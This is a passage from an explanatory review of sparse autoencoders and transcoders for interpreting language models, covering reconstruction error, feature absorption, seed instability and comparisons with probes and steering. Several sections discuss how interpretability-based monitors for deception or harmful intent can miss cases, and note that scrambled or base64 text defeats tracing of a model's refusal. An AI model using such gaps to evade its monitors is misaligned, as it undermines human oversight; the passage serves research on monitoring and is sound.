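A better encoder, which used a search algorithm to choose the best latents for each activation, cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part also stays constant beyond a million latents, the largest size in Gemma Scope, larger dictionaries alone will never remove it. That would be consistent with the error floor in OpenAI's scaling laws, and the curved surfaces that Zaher and colleagues proposed could produce this kind of error.

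### Layers and data the dictionaries did not cover

Anthropic covered only the middle of Sonnet, and OpenAI covered only one layer near the end of GPT-4. Even a perfect copy of one layer would show what the model represents at that point, but not how it arrived there or what it does next.

Templeton and colleagues believed that many features are in *cross-layer superposition*, meaning that several layers each supply a part. Training rarely favours keeping a feature in one layer if the parts add up to the right total. Suppose layers 10, 12 and 20 add 2, 1 and 1 units in a feature's direction. A dictionary for the residual stream after layer 15 can capture a strength of 3, because the stream sums the earlier contributions, but it misses the unit added by layer 20. A dictionary for layer 10's output alone would capture only 2. The team also expected many features to be spread across attention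 heads, the separate components within an attention layer.

The training data also limited what the dictionaries captured. Anthropic studied a version of Sonnet already trained as an assistant, but trained the dictionaries on text without the chat format. Templeton and colleagues called this a superficial limitation that more representative data could fix. Google DeepMind later found that dictionaries trained on a base model mostly work on a chat model, which partly supports this view.

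OpenAI's 64-token passages excluded longer-range behaviour and may also have made GPT-4 look easier to reconstruct than it is. Lieberum and colleagues had found that autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. Engels and colleagues therefore ignored the first 200 tokens of each passage in their tests, a cutoff that would exclude all of OpenAI's data.

### What a partial dictionary can still show

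An incomplete dictionary is better for discovering that a model represents something than for ruling it out. If a latent for security flaws activates on a program, and tests confirm what the latent responds to, the finding holds even if many other latents are missing. When no such latent activates, the model may still represent the flaw in the part that the dictionary left out.

Templeton and colleagues took the Golden Gate Bridge latent's response to pictures as a sign that latents can work beyond their training data. A latent for security flaws responded to both vulnerable code and discussions of such flaws. The team hoped that a dictionary trained on text about a danger would also detect real instances of it. This would help with safety because a monitor has to work in situations its designers did not foresee.

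But these are selected latents, so they show only that some latents transfer to images, not that the dictionary captures images as well as it captures text.

### Replacing part of every layer

Cross-layer transcoders address two of these limits, because they cover every MLP layer and can use a single latent to represent a feature spread across several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained them on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model.

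| Subject model | Latents in total | Active latents per token | Average normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

These errors concern the outputs of MLP layers, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's figure for Sonnet's residual stream.

A replacement model can work poorly even when the error in each layer is fairly low, because errors build up as each layer receives activations already altered by earlier replacements. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model at once, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding, since the team kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. But the team left the attention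 layers in place, so the replacement still relied on a large part of the original model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives about 50% as the result for full replacement.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error back, much as Anthropic did when steering Sonnet, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The corrected version then matches the original exactly, so they measure how much of its output depends on the errors. Suppose an output gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error, while that latent gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from errors. The *replacement score* counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid errors, so it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The *completeness score* is a weighted average of the share of input at each step that doesn't come from errors, so it lies between 80%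 and 90%.

Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base had an average completeness score of 90% on 100 prompts, but a replacement score of only 62%. These scores mean that errors supplied about a tenth of the input at a typical step, but more than a third of the influence on the output came from errors at one step or another.

The transcoder was least accurate in the middle layers. With ten active latents in every layer, it left over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 unexplained, compared with under 4% in the last layer. Letting it divide its 360 active latents among the layers reduced the error in those layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Doubling the total number of latents cut the average error by about 11%. At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents, though the researchers tested only a fourfold range of sizes.

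The measures again gave different rankings. A transcoder using JumpReLU left 32% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for the one with ten active latents per layer, but had a slightly higher replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the JumpReLU transcoder having more active latents, which gave influence more paths that avoid the errors.

### Right outputs by the wrong route

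A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the one the model uses. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original and the corrected model. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the differences grew considerably over later layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse even though they reconstructed activations better.

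For example, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a path through seven steps of Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed those steps into latents in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it hides a chain that the original model may use, in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

Holding attention fixed hides other steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the method traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

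Errors can also hide nearly all of the mechanism behind a response. In one test, a user asked for malware in text with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the activity the method found on the request consisted of errors, so the researchers could not trace what caused the refusal. They found informative mechanisms on many other prompts despite the errors, which is good evidence that partial explanations are useful. But the explanation failed on the kind of unusual text that people often use to try to get around a model's safeguards.

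### Proving a limit on the error

Average results on ordinary text do not show how bad the error can get. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. Their overlap score is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share 15 latents score 15/25, or 0.6. In the worst layer, replacing one word with a synonym gave scores between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and tool. Rephrasing the whole sentence gave scores between 0.05 and 0.38.

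The models themselves may react to the wording, so the dictionaries were not necessarily at fault. Replacing one word changed the underlying model's predicted next token 21% of the time.

Ladner and Althoff therefore also compared each copy with what it was supposed to match. They looked for the largest error in any single coordinate within a region of activations around a sentence and its variants. Searching for bad cases gives a lower limit on this error, and a verification program can prove an upper limit for the whole region. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers. The rise in the lower limit shows that the copies got worse, not just that the proofs became looser.

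They then retrained OpenAI's autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 small to reduce the worst error. The proven limit on that error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active latents fell by 81%, to 14. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active latents would remain in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording. Their proofs cover one layer at a time because verification programs cannot yet handle a whole language model.

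## Do the latents mean what their labels say, and is there one correct set?

In tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found latents much easier to interpret than single neurons. Later tests on smaller open models showed that a latent can be inactive on text that fits its label perfectly, and that two training runs on the same data can produce largely different latents. Because of this variation between runs, a sparse autoencoder probably does not find the one correct list of a model's features. The latents may still be useful, because a description can be informative even if other descriptions are possible.

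### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A latent's *specificity* is the share of its activations at which the labelled concept is present. Its *sensitivity* is the share of the concept's appearances that activate the latent.

Suppose the word "stop" appears 100 times in a text, 10 of them after "don't" or "can't", and a latent is active on exactly those 10. If its label is "the word stop", specificity is 100% but sensitivity is 10%. If its label is "stop after don't or can't", both are 100%.

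Researchers usually label a latent by reading texts that activate it. They can detect poor specificity when some of these texts don't fit the label, but they can't detect poor sensitivity this way because they don't see the texts that should have activated the latent but didn't.

### Anthropic's tests of specificity

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus compare each latent's label with the text that activated it, on a scale from 0 to 3:

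| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The label relates to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | The label relates loosely to the activating text, or relates to text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text |

Researchers scored how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents fitted its label. The labels were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations fitted well, but weak ones less so. For example, the transit latent activated weakly on repair instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. The team suggested several possible reasons, including interference between overlapping directions, slightly wrong labels and flaws in the autoencoder. It was not very concerned about the weak activations, because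 strong ones influence the model's behaviour most.

The team had picked these four latents because they were easy to describe, so their scores are weak evidence about a typical latent. To test more typical ones, the team compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each latent and neuron, then used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for latents on average. The random latents also scored higher than the neurons on the specificity scale.

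The researchers also tested whether latents in the residual stream merely tracked single neurons in earlier MLP layers. They compared the activity of each latent in a random sample from the smallest dictionary with that of every neuron in all the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

The dictionary contains directions that nobody would have found by inspecting neurons one at a time. But the model may not use those directions as units, since an autoencoder could produce new, readable directions of its own.

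### Measuring sensitivity

Anthropic's researchers said sensitivity was harder to measure. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and a latent may represent something narrower than its label. They made only a basic check, the multilingual test of the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI approached the same problem by treating an explanation as a prediction of when the latent will be active. *Recall* is the share of the latent's activations that the explanation predicts, and *precision* is the share of the explanation's predictions that are correct. An overly broad explanation has high recall and low precision, which corresponds to high specificity and low sensitivity.

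In earlier OpenAI work on neurons, one neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score because the scoring method depended mostly on recall. Gao and colleagues cited this example and expected such mistakes to become more serious as larger dictionaries produced more specific latents.

Measuring precision with explanations in English would have required too many expensive runs of GPT-4. The researchers instead used Neuron to Graph, a cheap method that explains a latent as a set of short token patterns:

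1. Take up to 16 passages that activate the latent.
2. Cut each passage from the front to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining token with a blank. If the latent stays active, the pattern accepts any token in that place.
4. Insert a blank at the start to check whether the position in the passage matters.

Recall was measured using up to 16 other activations. Results varied widely between latents. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 in one example, and 0.06 and 0.05 in another.

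On GPT-2 small, the token patterns generally worked best for dictionaries with many latents and few active at once. Their recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. This suggests that TopK removes many spurious weak activations. But the patterns can describe only simple wording, so a low score may mean that the latent represents something more abstract.

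Gao and colleagues reported these scores only for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, they gave only their impression that many activations were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They thought better methods, more latents and more training might solve this.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without using labels, so a badly written label could not lower a latent's score. They gave 15 passages that activated a latent to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the share of the new passages that activated it.

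They applied this test to a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents that scored highly on automated interpretability, most were active on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, people rated a sample without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Most of the failures were therefore probably due to the latents rather than the passages.

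Six percent may be too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and removed the 79% that were too rare or often became inactive when the surrounding text was cut short. They acknowledge that this filtering may have favoured simpler latents. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from about 65,000 latents to a million.

### Splitting and absorption

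One reason for low sensitivity is that larger dictionaries divide concepts differently. Anthropic's single latent for San Francisco, for example, became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew. This *feature splitting* does little harm if each part has a clear meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a latent for words starting with L that splits into one for capital L and one for lowercase l.

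They also describe a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they call *feature absorption*. A broad latent stops responding to some of its cases because narrower latents represent them instead, leaving gaps that the broad latent's label does not reflect.

Absorption follows from the pressure towards sparsity. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The word always starts with S, so its activation is (1, 1). A dictionary can copy this activation exactly in two ways:

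| | Active latents on "short" | Copy | L1 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | (1, 0) at strength 1 and (0, 1) at strength 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Absorption | (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Training favours absorption because it has the lower penalty. The "starts with S" latent stays active on other words that start with S, but not on "short". A penalty on the number of active latents also favours absorption, because absorption reduces the number active on "short" from two to one.

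Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, the autoencoder absorbed the broader feature into the latent for the narrower one.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by having the model name the first letter of a word. In one dictionary of 16,384 latents, a latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short", while a latent for the word "short" was active. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount.

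Interventions showed that the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. Removing the whole latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers took out that component first, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably undercounts it, since it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, therefore also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

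First letters are an artificial test case, chosen because the right answer is known for every word. The same pressure should exist wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". A latent for deception could have similar gaps if the dictionary also contained latents for particular kinds of deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts.

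One response to absorption is Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind used in Gemma Scope 2. It also trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first part and "short" is not. On the activation (1, 1), the first part has a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active and 2 if it is not, so training favors keeping it active. This does not prevent absorption between two latents in the same part.

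### Do two training runs find the same latents?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. If a model has one true set of features and autoencoders reliably find it, the seed should make little difference to what they learn.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between the two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

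Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. In each of nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents that appeared in only one dictionary had lower interpretability scores on average, but many were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest latent in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have found the direction for those citations in the model's activations.

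The overlap rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. It was higher for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the design Anthropic used, than for TopK autoencoders, the design OpenAI used. These differences help explain why earlier studies were more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for instance, reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% of latents in common, but with smaller ReLU dictionaries.

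According to Google DeepMind, all the Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, so similar latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma are weaker evidence of shared features than they appear to be.

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. Stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable ones individually contributed little and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

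They also argue that different latents can describe the same underlying structure. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent any point in the plane using at most two of them at a time. So can the same three arrows rotated by 60 degrees. Each arrow in one set is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in the other, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the two sets have no latents in common, although they cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the same individual directions.

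This eases the concern about disagreement between seeds more for reconstruction than for labels, because people label individual latents, and those differ from seed to seed.

### Can researchers take a latent apart?

The ideal set of units would be unique, complete and *atomic* (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set canonical and tests whether dictionaries are complete and atomic.

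A method called stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If an added latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the smaller dictionary already had that information, adding the latent duplicates it and the error rises.

They tried this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Larger dictionaries contained both kinds of latent. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher where this latent was active than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's error was 13% higher.

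Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. Training for sparsity encourages such combinations, much as it encourages absorption. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one per combination, a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, although "blue square" is not a more basic concept than "blue" or "square".

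To test whether latents can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. This *meta-autoencoder* had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

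The parts were also similar to latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. This is good evidence that what counts as one unit depends partly on the size of the dictionary. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts don't fully account for the Einstein latent. A model could also represent Einstein as a single concept and still have its direction lie close to those of related concepts such as science.

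### Would a random network pass the same tests?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good test of learned features should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of the models:

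- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token
- the original model before any training
- a control in which every token enters the trained model as fresh random noise, so that no word has a consistent representation

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a set of passages were the right ones. The scores for random networks were often close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models, and only the control scored near chance.

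This is probably because a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to explain. Even a random network turns each word into a fairly consistent activation, which an autoencoder can find. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers".

Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and this measure did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some latents that responded to many different tokens were still easy to explain. In random networks, each latent's activity stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens, much as in Anthropic's 2023 test with scrambled weights.

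The researchers stress that autoencoders may well find meaningful features in trained models. Their result casts doubt on the average interpretability score, which rates a latent for "papers" as highly as one for errors in code. It also weakens Anthropic's comparison with neurons, which relied partly on such a score and did not use a version of Sonnet with random weights as a control. It does not undermine the evidence for individual latents that passed further tests, such as the one for code errors.

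### How large were the tests?

Most of the critical evidence comes from much smaller models and dictionaries than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Subject model | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity and feature splitting | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million latents |
| Correlation with neurons | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million |
| Sensitivity | Gemma 2 2B | 1 million |
| Absorption in Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | about 65,000 |
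| Overlap between seeds (Paulo and Belrose) | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 |
| Stitching | GPT-2 small | about 98,000 |
| Random networks | Pythia-6.9B | about 262,000 |

Outsiders cannot repeat these tests on Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. As dictionaries grew, sensitivity and the overlap between seeds fell, and absorption became more common. If these trends continued, the 2024 dictionaries would be worse on all three measures.

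That is a long extrapolation, however, because Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 250 times as many latents as the one in the Llama test. OpenAI trained on 40 billion tokens, five times as many as in the Pythia test, and longer training increased the overlap. A seed test on either laboratory's largest autoencoder would require a second full training run.

### Does a useful description have to be unique?

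When two dictionaries disagree, researchers have no known set of correct features to check them against. Templeton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. Most machine learning has a clear objective, but here reconstruction and sparsity are only proxies for interpretability, and it is unclear how to balance them. Chanin and colleagues' experiment with artificial data shows how misleading these proxies can be. They knew the true features, but training still produced a dictionary that misrepresented them because its loss was lower than that of an accurate one.

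Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues reach a similar view. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and suggest either looking for them with other methods or trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

How much this matters depends on what the latents are used for. It is a serious problem for enumerative safety, the hope of guaranteeing a model's behaviour from a full list of its features. If the list changes with the random seed, a latent for some dangerous concept may be missing because of the autoencoder's training run, even though the model represents that concept.

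The lack of a single correct set of latents matters much less for exploration. If the explanation of an unexpected latent holds up when tested on new text and by steering, it does not matter that another dictionary would have divided the same activations differently.

A monitor for deception needs latents that are active whenever the model is being deceptive, but it does not need a unique dictionary. Because of absorption, a single well-labelled latent may not be enough, and Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may take many more latents than expected.

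## Do the dictionaries beat simpler methods at useful tasks?

In most direct comparisons, simpler methods have matched or beaten sparse autoencoders. Linear probes usually detect a known concept more accurately, and a written instruction usually steers a model better. Sparse autoencoders have been most useful for finding things that nobody had thought to label, where a probe has no labeled examples to train on.

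### What the laboratories had compared by mid-2024

Templeton and colleagues compared steering with latents to a simple alternative on seven concepts. For each concept they took one or two texts that contained it and one or two that did not, and calculated a steering vector:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The researchers added multiples of this vector to Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and adjusted the strength by hand. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the latent steered the model usefully. For gender bias and agreement, the latent and the vector worked about equally well. The researchers also looked at the texts that most activated directions built this way, but could not interpret any of them.

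This design could not show which method is better in general. The team had picked seven cases in which steering with a latent already worked, so the results could not include a case where only the vector worked. They also judged the outputs by eye, without scoring them.

Building the vectors from only one or two examples was a further handicap. Suppose a concept corresponds to the first coordinate of a toy activation. A text with the concept has the activation (3, 0, 2), and a text without it has (0, 2, 1). The difference is (3, −2, 1), but only the 3 belongs to the concept. The rest comes from other differences between the two texts. Averaging over more texts cancels much of this noise. With 72 texts of each kind instead of one, the noise shrinks by a factor of about √72, or 8.5, if the incidental differences are independent.

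Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that in most applications "we may not be limited to the few-shot regime", and that other steering vectors might then work as well as latents or better.

The other laboratories had little more evidence. Gao and colleagues left steering, anomaly detection and circuit tracing to future work, and their test on 61 known concepts did not include full linear probes. In Google DeepMind's trial on GPT-2 XL, latents had done better than the simpler method on anger and worse on weddings.

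### The argument for training a dictionary once

Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons to expect dictionaries to have an advantage anyway. The first was that a dictionary only has to be trained once to yield millions of directions. That training takes a lot of compute, but finding the right latent afterward typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a probe may need its own dataset for every concept.

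The other reason was that researchers can use a dictionary to discover concepts without first guessing what they are. When they train probes, they have to guess, and they may guess wrong. The team's example was a small model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that meant "black piece here" or "white piece here", but the model represented whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

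The cost argument has weakened because language models can now write the datasets. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) generated training examples for less than $0.00006 each and used 144 per concept, or less than one cent per concept. They trained supervised dictionaries for 16,000 concepts, and at that rate the examples would cost about $140. Examples for a million concepts would cost less than $9,000. Neither figure includes the compute for running the subject model. But this approach still needs a list of concepts, and the team took theirs from the labels of a sparse autoencoder's latents.

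### Latents as classifiers

In October 2024 Anthropic tested whether latents could help detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used synthetic prompts to train some classifiers on latents and others on raw activations. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of a million latents, and a smaller 18-layer model.

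A prompt has many tokens, so the classifier needs some way to combine them. When the team used each latent's highest value across the prompt, latents did as well as or slightly better than raw activations on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on a separate "human" dataset.

Latents had a larger advantage when the prompts were in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or in base64. Their AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

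The dictionaries' training data included extra biology text, which improved the results on every dataset except the human one. A general-purpose dictionary might have done worse. The researchers also trained a classifier on only the reconstruction error, and it performed about as well as the others. They suggested that shrinkage leaves a trace of each active latent in the error. The researchers advised that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable when accuracy mattered most.

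Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test. They collected 113 two-class datasets on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines. For each, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token and found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes. They then trained a classifier on those latents and, for comparison, five ordinary kinds of classifier on the full activations, including linear probes and small neural networks.

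The researchers tested whether latents would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new examples, once with latents among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked latents on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including latents as an option slightly lowered the average test AUC.

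The researchers expected latents to help more when the data was poor, because a few meaningful units might generalise better than thousands of raw coordinates. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one class to as little as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, latents gave no meaningful improvement in any of these settings.

Latents also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent worked in every language the team reported, but the team chose it by hand from a dictionary 256 times as large.

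### Why Anthropic's classifiers looked better

Kantamneni and colleagues give two possible reasons why their results differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic studied a single task, which may have been one of the few that favour latents. Its baseline may also have been too weak, because it combined raw activations by taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt.

Taking the highest value of each activation coordinate across tokens can make a concept appear present when no token contains it. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 1), and a prompt has two tokens with activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both have an inner product of 0 with (1, 1), so neither contains the concept. But the highest value of each coordinate is 1, so the combined activation is (1, 1), which matches the concept exactly. Taking the highest value of each latent across tokens avoids this, because each latent already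 measures a whole direction.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a better baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token. The share of datasets on which latents won depended heavily on the comparison:

| How the latent classifier reads the prompt | How the ordinary classifiers read it | Latents win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
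| Better of the two methods above | Better of last token and learned weights | 8.7% |

The second comparison alone would have made latents look far more competitive than they were. In a post on the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they "were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs". The improvements disappeared each time they found a strong baseline.

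### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's test from March 2025 was closer to a real monitoring task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested the classifiers on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data, such as jailbreaks.

A linear probe on the full activation detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new kinds of prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. A set of about 20 could, and it also worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation also did worse than one trained on the original, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

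It is hard for a dictionary to outperform a linear probe, because the probe can already use any direction in the activation and the dictionary can help only by narrowing the search. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so these results do not prove that latents are meaningless. They do count against using latents as monitors when labelled examples are available.

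One possible explanation is that autoencoders find few of the right directions. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

### Steering against prompting and other vectors

In Anthropic's October 2024 study of social bias, steering with the latent for multiple perspectives at a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the same test. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%.

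In preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, instructing the model in its prompt had intended and unintended effects comparable to those of steering with latents. The researchers did not test ordinary steering vectors.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and lowered its benchmark scores.

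*AXBENCH* compared many more methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each of four layers, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to steer it into including the concept in its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported the score on the other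 half.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

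The difference between averages is the same kind of vector that Anthropic had tested in its seven cases, but computed from 144 examples. In the steering test, it beat the latent selected by label on 59% of concepts. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but steered worse than latents, so a direction that identifies a concept well may not be good for producing it.

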